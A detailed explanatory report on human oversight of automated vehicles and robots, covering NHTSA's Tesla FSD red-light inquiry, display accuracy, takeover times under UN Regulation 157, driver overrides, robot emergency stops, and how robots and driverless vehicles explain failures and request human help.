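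The reports mostly describe cars going through red lights or into lanes of oncoming traffic. At least some of the cars appear to have stopped at the light, then set off while it was still red. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem. Some drivers complained that FSD displayed the wrong colour for the light, or gave no warning of what it was about to do.

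Because FSD is a partial automation system, Tesla can answer that the driver is responsible for stopping at red lights. NHTSA is concerned that an unexpected action may "forestall the driver's supervision", meaning that the action is over before the driver can step in. The agency is assessing whether drivers had any warning and enough time to respond.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December, treats missing information about the car's intentions as part of the alleged defect. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and 4 media reports. It asks whether FSD's indications of its "intended driving responses" are accurate, conspicuous and early enough for a driver to supervise safely. An indication can meet one of these requirements and fail another, as when an arrow shows the correct turn but appears only as the car enters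 the junction, too late to help the driver.

For every crash, Tesla must supply a timeline that begins 30 seconds before the first violation. It must include how FSD classified the traffic light, what FSD planned to do and in which lane, how it showed the plan to the driver, and what the driver did. Tesla must also assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. This would help an investigator distinguish a driver who ignored a visible plan to run the light from one who saw a plan to stop or no plan at all.

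The letter also asks for every alert that FSD gives when it takes an action that may break a traffic law. Such alerts can't solve the whole problem, because a car that mistakes a red light for green calculates that its action is legal and gives no alert. The driver's best chance of noticing the mistake is a display that always shows the detected light and the planned response.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. On 12 January Tesla asked for more time. It said that 8,313 records still needed manual review and that it was also answering two other large information requests. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some answers to 23 February. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) then gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and design changes, including any studies of how drivers respond.

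Electrek and Carrier Management (2026) both describe this case as a separate investigation, and the March upgrade to an engineering analysis did not cover it. On 19 October, La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed it among Tesla's regulatory concerns and reported no outcome. The complaints remain allegations, and like the visibility crashes, they can't show how often FSD makes these errors.

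### When the displayed plan differs from the executed one

One of NHTSA's questions is about conflicts between what FSD indicates and what it plans to do. Such a conflict can be worse than having no display, because it reassures the driver at the wrong moment. Suppose a car attempts 10 dangerous manoeuvres in a year, and its display wrongly shows a safe plan during 4 of them. A driver who relies on the display will catch at most 6 in time and respond late to the other 4, whereas a correct display would give an attentive driver a chance to stop all 10.

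What a machine does can differ from what it showed the operator for several reasons. The machine may change its plan after the operator has looked. The display may show a navigation route that goes straight on when the steering software has chosen a turn-only lane. A robot arm may start the right movement and slip. Explanations written by a language model carry a further risk. Mazzola and colleagues point out that such explanations may not reflect how the system reached its decision.

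Tesla's latest display, Reality View in version 15 of FSD, shows a realistic moving picture of the car and its surroundings as if from a camera above. InfoCity's *Tesla представила автопилот FSD v15 с обзором от третьего лица* (2026) reproduces a post in which Tesla says the feature "lets you see & control what FSD is planning to do". The display marks the next turn, the roundabout exit and the chosen parking space. This is more than many cars show, and it is directly relevant to NHTSA's complaint about unannounced manoeuvres.

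The control was less complete at launch. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes a tester who could see which parking space FSD had picked but got no response when he tapped another. He had to switch to manual driving, select the space and turn FSD back on. In late November Elon Musk promised an update that would let drivers point to a spot on the screen and send the car there, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

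TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update* reports that the picture also lags about a second behind the road. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres in that time. Musk attributes the delay to limited computing power and says a change could cut it by roughly 35%, which would reduce the distance to about 9 metres. The lag hardly matters when choosing a parking space, but at a junction it could take away the whole second of notice in the red-light example if the arrows are as late as the picture.

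Artificial intelligence generates the picture, so it isn't a direct record of what FSD has detected. Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention* (2026), a hostile review, says even some owners are unsure which objects the car has detected. A cruder display that draws a symbol for each detected object at least leaves a visible gap when the car misses one.

Published accounts disagree about how closely the image is tied to the driving. Autotypos says a second model composes the image from the same visual information, separately from the driving decision. Teslarati says the model that steers also produces the image. Musk's explanation of the delay, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), mentions feeding newer features into the layers that generate the image, which seems to fit Autotypos's account better. Neither account establishes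 whether the arrows always match the path the car is about to follow.

An engineer could use the car's logs to check the display's accuracy by comparing the position shown for 2 seconds ahead with the car's actual position 2 seconds later, over thousands of manoeuvres. Small errors in distance matter less than showing the wrong action or lane, such as a stop when the car then starts. The team should count these more serious errors separately, since a good average could hide them, and should look most closely at manoeuvres where the driver intervened.

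Designers can also prevent some mismatches by basing the display on the same plan that the software sends to the steering and brakes, and by removing the displayed path if the data are out of date. When the plan changes, the machine can show the new one for a second before starting it, unless waiting would be dangerous. A car that suddenly detects a child in the road should brake at once and explain afterwards.

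## Handing over control and letting people override

Operators need to be able to stop or correct a machine when they see that its plan is wrong, and to take over at its request when it reaches its limits. In both cases, control passes to a person within seconds, and for part of that time it can be unclear who is in charge.

### From the request to steady driving

Suppose a car with conditional automation requests a takeover while its driver is reading on a tablet. The times below are assumed and are measured from the start of the request.

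| Step | Finished after | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | 0.5 s | The driver takes the tone for a phone notification |
| Look at the road | 1.2 s | The driver looks at the car's display instead |
| Put hands and feet back | 2 s | The tablet is in the way |
| Understand the scene | 3 s | The driver misses a motorcycle in the next lane |
| Decide and begin to act | 3.5 s | The driver brakes when changing lanes was safer |
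| Stabilise the car | 10 s | The driver steers too hard and then overcorrects |

The steps overlap, since a driver can assess the road while reaching for the wheel. A vibrating seat may speed up the first step, but it won't make a crowded junction easier to understand.

Researchers disagree about when takeover time ends. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, measures it from the request to the driver's first conscious input, which usually means turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Other researchers measure only until the driver's hands reach the wheel. Liang and colleagues prefer the later point because two studies found that the time to get hands and feet back hardly changes with the situation, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The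 driver in the table took 2 seconds to put hands on the wheel and 3.5 seconds to make the first conscious input.

A driver can take over quickly but badly. In the heartbeat study, drivers with the uncertainty display reacted about as fast as the other group but stayed further from the stopped vehicle. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover quality and no agreed standard. Even a sensible indicator can mislead. A long minimum time to collision suggests a safe takeover, but the driver may have braked so abruptly that the car behind nearly hit them. Tests should therefore report takeover time, closest approach and strongest braking together.

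Drivers also take longer to recover their attention than to touch the controls. *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites an on-road study in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to their normal pattern of looking at the road ahead.

### How long drivers take

The largest synthesis is a 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, which covered 129 studies. According to a summary by Liang and colleagues, mean takeover times in 520 cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not using a handheld device, and when the request combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect.

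The individual studies in the review suggest which differences matter most. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), younger drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic added only 0.18 seconds. Yoon and colleagues (2019) compared seven kinds of request, with these average takeover times:

| Request | Driver watching a video | Driver on the phone |
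|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 2.42 s | 2.56 s |
| Sound only | 2.23 s | 2.32 s |
| Vibration only | 2.18 s | 2.49 s |
| Visual and sound | 1.97 s | 2.11 s |
| Visual and vibration | 1.88 s | 2.15 s |
| Sound and vibration | 2.05 s | 2.18 s |
| All three | 1.95 s | 2.22 s |

Takeover requests that used two channels worked better than those that used one, but adding a third channel gave no further benefit. Drivers responded about half a second faster to the best request than to the worst, and a car at 108 km/h travels 15 metres in that time. In most conditions the standard deviation of response times was about a second, so the choice of request mattered less than who was driving.

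These averages partly depend on how much time the experimenters allowed. In a study by Wu and colleagues (2024), drivers took over in 2.07 seconds when they had 3 seconds available and in 3.47 seconds when they had 11. People can hurry when time is short, so the shorter time is a poor measure of how long they need.

Results from real cars are also hard to apply. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The drivers were probably test drivers who were already watching the road, so a carmaker can learn little from this average about how quickly a customer who is reading would take over.

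### The slowest drivers

A few drivers take far longer than average, and they determine how long the time budget has to be. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a common way to model such data. If the median takeover time is m and the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ, the share of drivers who have done nothing by time t is

P(T > t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − ln m) / σ)

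where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Assume a median of 3 seconds and a σ of 0.5. At 5 seconds, (ln 5 − ln 3)/0.5 is 1.02, which leaves 15% of drivers late.

A driver's first input also has to come early enough to be useful. Li and colleagues (2021), whom Liang and colleagues cite, tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds between that input and the hazard. Four seconds was the shortest buffer that met their collision target. The last column applies the four-second buffer to the assumed distribution.

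| Time budget | No input before time runs out | Less than 4 s left after the first input |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 15% | 99% |
| 7 s | 4.5% | 50% |
| 10 s | 0.8% | 8% |
| 15 s | 0.06% | 0.5% |

Experiments often give drivers seven seconds to take over, which seems comfortable for the average driver but is too short for half of drivers by the stricter measure. The spread of response times matters as much as the median. If σ were 0.7, the share of drivers with no input after 10 seconds would rise from 0.8% to 4.3%, even though the median would stay the same.

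Small experiments can't measure this tail. If 0.8% of drivers are late, a test with 32 people has a 77% chance of finding none.

### Longer budgets and earlier notice

A driver who gets a takeover request long before any visible problem may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues argue that results improve as drivers get more time to take over, but only up to a point, and then slowly decline. Instead of giving everyone more time, they propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. From published recommendations, they calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

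That 6-second figure is a rough guide at best. It comes from subtracting average takeover times from the time budgets that researchers had recommended, so it depends on which budgets they tested. Nobody has yet fitted the rise and decline to data. Prediction also helps only if the car detects the problem early enough to time its request.

Adapting the time budget can go wrong too. After two user studies, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Your Interface, Your Control* longer budgets for harmless events in complex surroundings and shorter ones for hazards in simple surroundings. A short budget may prompt a typical driver to hurry, but it leaves a slow driver less time when being late can cause a crash.

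When a handover can be predicted well in advance, as at a motorway exit, the car can request it in stages. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) reports a driving-simulator study of 32 people by researchers at Pennsylvania State University. They compared a single request with a sequence of information, warning and command, using speech, moving graphics or both. With the staged request, drivers were quicker to look at the road and take over, and they reported more trust and less mental workload. People who waited for the command before acting benefited most, which is encouraging because they would probably do worst with a single late request. Women also benefited more than men, but that comparison rests on very few people.

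At 108 km/h, a staged request might work like this. The wording and distances are invented.

1. At 1,800 metres, a minute before the exit: "You'll drive from the next exit."
2. At 900 metres: "Put the tablet away. Exit in 30 seconds."
3. At 450 metres: "Take over now."

None of this helps with a burst tyre, which allows no time for the first two stages.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has the most detailed rules for takeovers. It covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. The United Nations lists 57 parties to it, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union but not the United States. The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally ends with the car stopped.

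| | Transition demand | Minimum risk manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| When it starts | On detecting a failure or unexpected event, or early enough to stop before a known one | At least 10 s into an unanswered demand, or at once after a severe failure |
| What the car does | Keeps driving, and may slow down | Slows to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s², with hazard lights on |
| What the driver gets | A visual signal with sound or vibration, stronger within 4 s and including vibration if the car is moving | A more urgent signal, such as flashing red hands on a wheel |
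| How it ends | The driver takes over or the manoeuvre starts | The driver takes over or the car stops |

Once stopped, the car may not set off again without the driver. The driver can't use the system again until the next engine start.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in the 10 seconds before the manoeuvre and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², a total of 524 metres. The regulation requires a sensor range of only 150 metres at that speed. The car therefore can't rely on a takeover request to deal with an obstacle it has just detected, and has to brake or steer round the obstacle by itself. The same calculation at 108 km/h gives about 413 metres, so the final command in the exit example comes just early enough.

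A driver who responds late is therefore in much less danger than the table of time budgets might suggest. If the driver has done nothing after 10 seconds, as with 0.8% of drivers, a working Level 3 system starts bringing the car to a stop. A stationary car in a motorway lane is still a hazard, and the regulation lets the car move to the hard shoulder first if it can change lanes safely.

After a driver falls asleep, 55 seconds can pass before the car begins to stop, which is nearly 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Once it judges the driver unavailable, it warns them for up to 15 seconds before demanding a takeover. It must then give them at least 10 seconds to respond before it begins to stop. Regulators accept this delay because the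 car is meant to be driving safely throughout.

These rules date from January 2023. The regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs lists the *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022), and its summaries of four later supplements don't mention takeover timing or override. A broader regulation for automated driving systems isn't yet in force, but the United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from the old one.

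Few drivers have tried such systems, and some carmakers have paused their Level 3 models. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight Dutch driving assessors in the back of a car in real traffic jams, with mock controls and a hidden human driver playing the automation. They told the assessors that they didn't need to watch the road, but most kept watching anyway, and they wanted to know the reason for each request. Ordinary drivers might behave differently. The researchers had also asked the assessors to describe what they were observing, which gave them a reason to keep watching.

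### How a driver takes control unasked

A driver who spots a problem before the car does won't wait for a request to take over. The designer must decide which actions count as an override, how strong they must be, how much control they transfer and how the car confirms the change.

Regulation 157 makes the result depend partly on whether the driver is holding the wheel:

| Driver's action | Holding the wheel | Not holding the wheel |
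|---|---|---|
| Steers beyond the threshold | System switches off | Not applicable |
| Brakes harder than the system | System switches off | Driver controls the braking, and the car keeps steering and requests a takeover |
| Presses the accelerator beyond the threshold | System switches off if this overrides its speed control | Driver may gain some control of speed, and the car keeps steering and requests a takeover |
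| Turns on an indicator | Car requests a takeover | Car requests a takeover |

In the middle rows, the car keeps steering after the driver brakes. If braking always switched off the whole system, nobody would be steering when a driver with a tablet in both hands stamped on the pedal. But partial control is easy to misunderstand. The driver may assume that braking switched everything off, or that the car is still controlling its speed. The takeover request is meant to end this partial control quickly.

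Designers must also set how hard the driver has to press or steer to override the automation. If the threshold is too low, a knee against the wheel can switch the automation off, but if it is too high, the driver may struggle to take over. The regulation requires a minimum force and duration for steering, adjusted according to whether the driver is paying attention. A firm turn is probably deliberate if the driver is looking at the road, but may be accidental if they are reaching into the back seat. Requiring the input to last half a second would filter out many knocks, but a car at 108 km/h would travel 15 metres in that time.

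The off switch needs similar protection, such as a double press. The car must also make sure that the driver is controlling the steering when the system switches off. It confirms the change by removing the active symbol and sounding an alert, unless it has already sounded one with a takeover request. Emergency braking stays on, but the car may not drop into a lesser mode that keeps steering or controlling speed, so the driver doesn't have to work out which functions are still active.

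An unintended override can be fatal if nobody notices it. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were circling near Miami, busy with a faulty landing-gear light, when the aircraft began a gentle descent. American investigators thought someone had probably pushed on a control column and switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. The two pilots' systems needed different forces to do this, about 15 and 20 pounds, so one panel could have shown altitude hold off while the other showed it on. A brief chime sounded as the aircraft left its altitude, but the crew didn't react. The crash killed 101 people.

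### A full accelerator press in Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The street had a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit and ended at a junction where the car needed to turn right but went straight on. The driver had turned on FSD. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

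The page is preliminary and gives no probable cause. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) says the finding suggests the software wasn't to blame. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* says the NTSB found that the driver caused the crash, but the agency has made no such finding. The article also reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches about FSD not being aggressive enough. Those searches can't show what he intended when he crashed.

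The pedal data show what input the car received, but not whether the driver meant to accelerate, mistook the accelerator for the brake or was unconscious. The NTSB hasn't said whether FSD was still steering. If it was, the car was in the mixed state that Regulation 157 is meant to end with a takeover request, though that regulation doesn't apply to partially automated cars or in the United States. Its counterpart for driver assistance, Regulation 171, leaves responsibility with the driver and requires that assistance not adversely affect the driver's control, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database.

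A car could limit its response to a fully pressed accelerator when other evidence suggests the driver pressed it by mistake. Here the limit was 30 mph and the road ahead ended. At an assumed acceleration of 5 m/s², the car would have gone from 30 to 70 mph in 3.6 seconds and 80 metres, too quickly to check with the driver. It could instead cap the speed at, say, 40 mph until the driver released the pedal and pressed it again. An impact at 40 mph has about a third of the energy of one at 70. But a driver sometimes needs full power, for example to get out of the path of a lorry, and the map or the cameras may be wrong.

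### Stopping and restarting a robot

For a worker beside a robot, the most important override is usually a stop. ISO 13850, the international emergency-stop standard, requires that a person be able to trigger the stop with a single action and that it take priority over the machine's other functions. The machine may cut power immediately or brake under control first. ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, distinguishes an emergency stop from a protective stop.

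| | Emergency stop | Protective stop |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A person, in an emergency | Usually a sensor, such as a scanner that detects someone too close |
| How often | Rarely | Possibly many times a day |
| Restart | Someone resets the control, then gives a separate start command | Can be automatic if the design makes that safe |

An emergency stop is a backup for other safeguards. Suppose a worker walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres a second, and the arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop. If a scanner triggers the stop after 0.1 seconds, the worker covers about 1 metre before the arm stops. If a colleague needs 2.5 seconds to see the danger and reach the emergency stop button, the worker covers nearly 5 metres.

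Resetting the control and starting the arm are separate steps because the person at the button may not see everyone in the area. If the reset also started the arm, a technician behind it would have no chance to get clear. When a robot restarts automatically after a protective stop, a worker may reach in during the pause because a paused robot looks just like one that has finished. A display reading "Paused. Will move when the area is clear" lets the worker know not to reach in.

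Stopping is sometimes the wrong response. A robot that holds a part with an electromagnet drops it when the power goes off. A two-legged robot may fall over, and a drone will fall out of the air. An arm that has pinned somebody against a table keeps them there when it stops, so industrial robots need a way for people to move the joints without motor power. ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, doesn't apply where such a stop would not reduce the risk.

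Moving to a safer place after a stop can also be wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres underneath it as it pulled towards the kerb. Its software had misjudged the collision and followed a rule to pull over, which usually makes sense. After a collision, a machine should call a person unless it has good evidence that nobody is trapped and it can move.

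### When the machine overrules the person

The introduction to Regulation 157 says the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules allow exceptions. A car may reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, and it may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. It must record each time it suppresses an input. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend GRVA/2026/13* (2026). Taken literally, the new wording would still overstate the driver's control, because the car may delay switching off.

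A driver whose controls stop working needs an explanation. Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving*, put 46 people in a simulator where the car either blocked their control or took it away, then showed a text message. Messages that explained why the car had acted improved understanding, trust and appropriate reliance more than messages about how control was now divided. But the text hardly changed how drivers judged the car's behaviour, so it is unlikely to make them approve of an intervention that seems unnecessary.

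Drivers looked at the display more when the car took control away than when it blocked their actions. This is a reason to keep the text short, since drivers may have to take over again within seconds. For example, "Cyclist on your left" gives both the reason for a blocked lane change and the direction to look.

### Who should have the last word

The main argument for final human authority is that machines can be wrong in ways they cannot detect. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings to the flight computers, which pushed the nose down sharply to protect the aircraft from a danger the pilots could see didn't exist. The captain pulled back, but the aircraft did not respond at first, and the plunge injured more than 100 people. Another argument is that it is hard to fairly hold a driver responsible for a car that overrode their steering.

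The person with authority may be drunk, panicking or unconscious. In May 2016, a trainee F-16 pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn and the aircraft dived. An automatic system pulled it up and saved him. A person who has the legal right to intervene but only 2 seconds to do so also has very little control over what happens.

Whether a machine should let its operator override it depends largely on which of them is usually right when they disagree. A machine can be right almost all the time and still be wrong in most disagreements. Suppose drivers fully press the accelerator a million times, and 10 of those presses are mistakes that would cause a crash. A car that blocks 90% of the mistakes and only 1 in 100,000 correct presses will block 9 mistakes and about 10 correct presses. As with warnings about rare hazards, more than half of its interventions are wrong.

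Those errors differ in how much harm they do. If blocking means that the car accelerates gently for a second, preventing 9 crashes is worth annoying 10 drivers, but if it means ignoring the brake pedal, a single error could kill someone. A reasonable starting point is therefore to let people slow a machine down at any time, but to let the machine check commands to go faster or move towards someone before carrying them out. This rule needs exceptions, such as when someone tells a robot to stop on a tram crossing.

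## Asking a person for help after a failure

A robot that has stopped safely but can't solve the problem alone has to ask a person for help. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, point out that the first people on the scene will often be homeowners, medical laboratory technicians or warehouse workers with no training in robotics. They also may not have been watching when the robot failed.

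### What a helper needs to know

The message "Grasp failed" identifies the step that went wrong but not the reason. If a kitchen robot can't pick up a cup, the cup may be out of reach, hidden behind a box, wedged between two bowls or missing, and each cause has a different remedy. A helper who tries four equally likely remedies in random order makes 1.5 wrong attempts on average. If each attempt takes two minutes, the helper wastes an average of three minutes.

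A better request covers four things. The wording is invented.

| What the helper needs | Example | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot was trying to do | "I was putting the blue cup in the dishwasher." | The helper moves the wrong cup |
| What stopped it | "The cup is 10 cm beyond my reach." | The helper clears the space around the cup |
| What it has tried | "I tried from both sides of the counter." | The helper sends it round the counter again |
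| What the person can do | "Move the cup to the front edge, then press Continue." | The helper moves the cup and leaves the robot waiting |

The whole 35-word message takes 14 seconds to say at 2.5 words per second. The robot could say only "I can't reach the blue cup. Please move it to the front edge", which takes about 5 seconds, and show the rest on a screen. In a field study, Love and colleagues found that older adults generally wanted short messages but wanted actionable detail after a failure.

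Sometimes a robot can identify what is wrong but not how a person could fix it. Das and colleagues cite Knepper and colleagues, who found that requests for help succeeded when the robot made clear which object it meant and told the person what to do. The robot in Das and colleagues' own study couldn't suggest a remedy, so people had to work one out from its explanation.

### Testing explanations on non-experts

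Das and colleagues simulated a robot that had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They combined five objects with six causes of failure to make 30 failures, and compared five levels of explanation. The examples paraphrase what people read when the object was out of sight.

| Explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| Failed action | The robot couldn't find the object |
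| Action and context | The robot couldn't find the object because something hid it |
| Action and history | The robot finished scanning the area but couldn't find the object |
| Action, context and history | The robot finished scanning the area but couldn't find the object because something hid it |

The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who made no mistakes in the first round, since they probably weren't novices. The other 70 watched three successful runs and then identified a cause and a solution for each of six failures, with no explanation. They did the same for 12 more failures with one of the five levels, with 13 to 15 people per level. The researchers scored how much each person improved between the two rounds.

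People who read the context got better at identifying causes than people who had no explanation (p = 0.001) or read only about actions (p = 0.014). They also improved more at choosing solutions than people with no explanation (p = 0.007). Combining context and history helped both with causes that people could see, such as a hidden object, and with faults inside the robot that they could not.

Das and colleagues recommend including both context and history, but their evidence for context is stronger. They report that people who read the history did better than people who read nothing, but they don't report a reliable advantage over people who read the same message without the history. The test was also easier than helping a real robot. A person who reads that something hid the object has almost been told which cause to select, and participants saw their score after each failure, so they could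 learn as they went.

### When a true explanation misleads

LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, filmed a real robot that had to pick up a screw and place it in a tray called a caddy. An experimenter caused three kinds of failure by emptying the screw bin, moving it, or putting the caddy out of reach. Each of 186 participants watched all three failures, each with a different kind of message:

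- The basic message was "I could not complete my task."
- The reactive message came after the failure and named the failed step, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw."
- The proactive message came when the robot noticed a problem that would make the next step fail. It named the problem and the step the robot would be unable to do.

The table shows how many people then picked the true cause from a list.

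| Failure | Basic | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The reactive message was accurate but misled many people. When the bin was empty, 52% of those who heard it concluded that the robot had failed to detect screws that were in the bin, compared with 5% of those who heard the basic message. A helper who believed this might clean the camera or adjust the lights instead of adding screws. People are much less likely to make this mistake if the robot says, "The screw bin is empty."

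Participants also thought the proactive message came at a better time, and 127 of the 186 preferred it. But it was both earlier and more informative than the others, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The researchers had also programmed the robot to check for problems like these, so it couldn't have given such a message about a problem they hadn't foreseen.

A robot can also ask for help too soon. LeMasurier and colleagues' robot could retry some steps up to three times, and one participant thought it made sense for a robot to troubleshoot before reporting. Another complained that the robot stood still for a long time and then gave no reason. A robot could avoid that complaint by announcing "Can't find a screw. Trying again" after the first failed attempt, and asking for help only if the retries fail.

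### Adjusting the detail

How much detail a robot should include in a request for help depends on the failure and on what the helper already knows. In Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues' *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), people worked with a robot to fill a shelf and helped when it failed. Their success depended on both the type of failure and the level of explanation. Their satisfaction with an explanation also depended on what the robot had told them earlier. A robot that has explained the same failure three times can probably leave the explanation out of its fourth request.

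Naoum and colleagues (2025) studied whether a robot could adjust the detail of its explanation to signs of confusion in the listener's behaviour. This could spare experienced helpers a long explanation, but a frown may mean that the person is annoyed or looking into the sun. A "Tell me more" button is simpler, although a confused person has to notice it.

### How robots produce explanations

The simplest method is to fill in a template. LeMasurier and colleagues represented the robot's job as a behaviour tree, a branching plan of goals and steps, and added checks for the conditions each step needed, such as an up-to-date camera image. When a check failed, the software inserted the check's description into a fixed sentence. The method is easy to verify, but it covers only the checks somebody has written.

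Scheltinga's *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* describes a similar system that answers two questions, "What is the robot's current status?" and "Why has the robot changed the path?" If an obstacle is close and the distance to the goal has grown, the system reports that the robot changed its path because of an obstacle.

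A robot can use a causal model to estimate how conditions affect its chance of success. In a hypothetical case, a robot succeeds in 90% of grasps when the object is within 80 cm and in 5% when it is further away. After failing to grasp a cup at 92 cm, the robot can look for the smallest change that would probably have worked and ask the helper to move the cup 12 cm closer. This advice will be wrong if the model leaves out something important, such as a wet handle.

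Language models can answer a much wider range of questions from a robot's logs, and some can also examine its camera images. A long log may not fit in the model's input, so some systems first retrieve the entries that seem most relevant to the question. If retrieval misses the decisive entry, the model has to explain the failure without it.

Scheltinga trained a language model on examples from 75 recordings of a simulated robot, then had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite its explanations for experts or non-experts at three lengths. The tailored versions generally did better in ratings by three language models and in a study with 17 roboticists. However, GPT-4o also wrote the example answers used in training and was one of the three models that rated the results, so its ratings may have favoured its own style. The study with roboticists tested only an expert version, so it doesn't show whether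 the simpler versions help non-experts.

### When a fluent explanation names the wrong cause

Das and colleagues also trained a neural network to write explanations word by word from the robot's position, speed, surroundings and the status of each action. They trained it on 60 simulated kitchen runs and tested it on 12 runs in an office with different objects. On average, it produced exactly the right explanation for about 82% of the failures.

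The system's wrong explanations read like normal sentences, but they gave the cause of a different failure. It confused objects that were too far away with objects that were too close to other objects, and it sometimes described a hidden object as too far away. A helper who followed that explanation would move the object closer, but it might still be hidden.

In a second study, 41 people judged the office failures. Those who read the network's explanations got much better at identifying causes than those who read none (p < 0.001). Their advantage in choosing solutions fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The researchers found no significant difference between generated and handwritten explanations, but with 12 to 15 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate one. They also trained ten versions of the network and chose the one that did best on the office runs,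 so the result may overstate how well it would work in a new building.

A log can reveal an error that the wording hides. In this invented case, a robot has failed to pick up a cup.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | Cup found at 92 cm |
| 14:02:06 | Maximum reach at this height: 80 cm |
| 14:02:08 | No path found for arm |
| 14:02:15 | Second attempt: no path found for arm |

A language model reads the log and writes, "I couldn't find the cup because a box was hiding it. Please move the box." This sounds plausible, but the first entry contradicts it. Software or an engineer could check such an explanation in five steps:

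1. Divide it into separate claims. Here, the claims are that the robot couldn't find the cup and that a box hid it.
2. Match each claim to a log entry or image from this attempt, and remove any claim that has none.
3. Confirm that the supposed cause was present before the failure.
4. Look for other causes that fit the same entries. "No path found" could also mean that the cup was wedged between two bowls, but the distances show that it was out of reach.
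5. After the helper acts, record whether the robot succeeded.

A success in step 5 suggests what caused the failure but doesn't prove it, because somebody who moves the box may also push the cup closer. If the log fits two causes, the robot can ask for something that fixes both, such as "Please move the cup closer and clear the space around it".

As with cockpit alerts, what a robot says should match what it shows, so both should come from the same verified record.

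### Remote helpers for driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi or lorry usually has no trained person beside it, so it sends its questions to a remote helper. Aurora (2026) and six other companies described how this works in letters to the US senator Edward Markey. A Motional vehicle, for example, stops safely and sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The helper can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. Zoox lets its helpers see what the vehicle detects and intends to do.

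The table combines the letters with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and helper.

| Company | What the helper can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
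| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, and as a last resort drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

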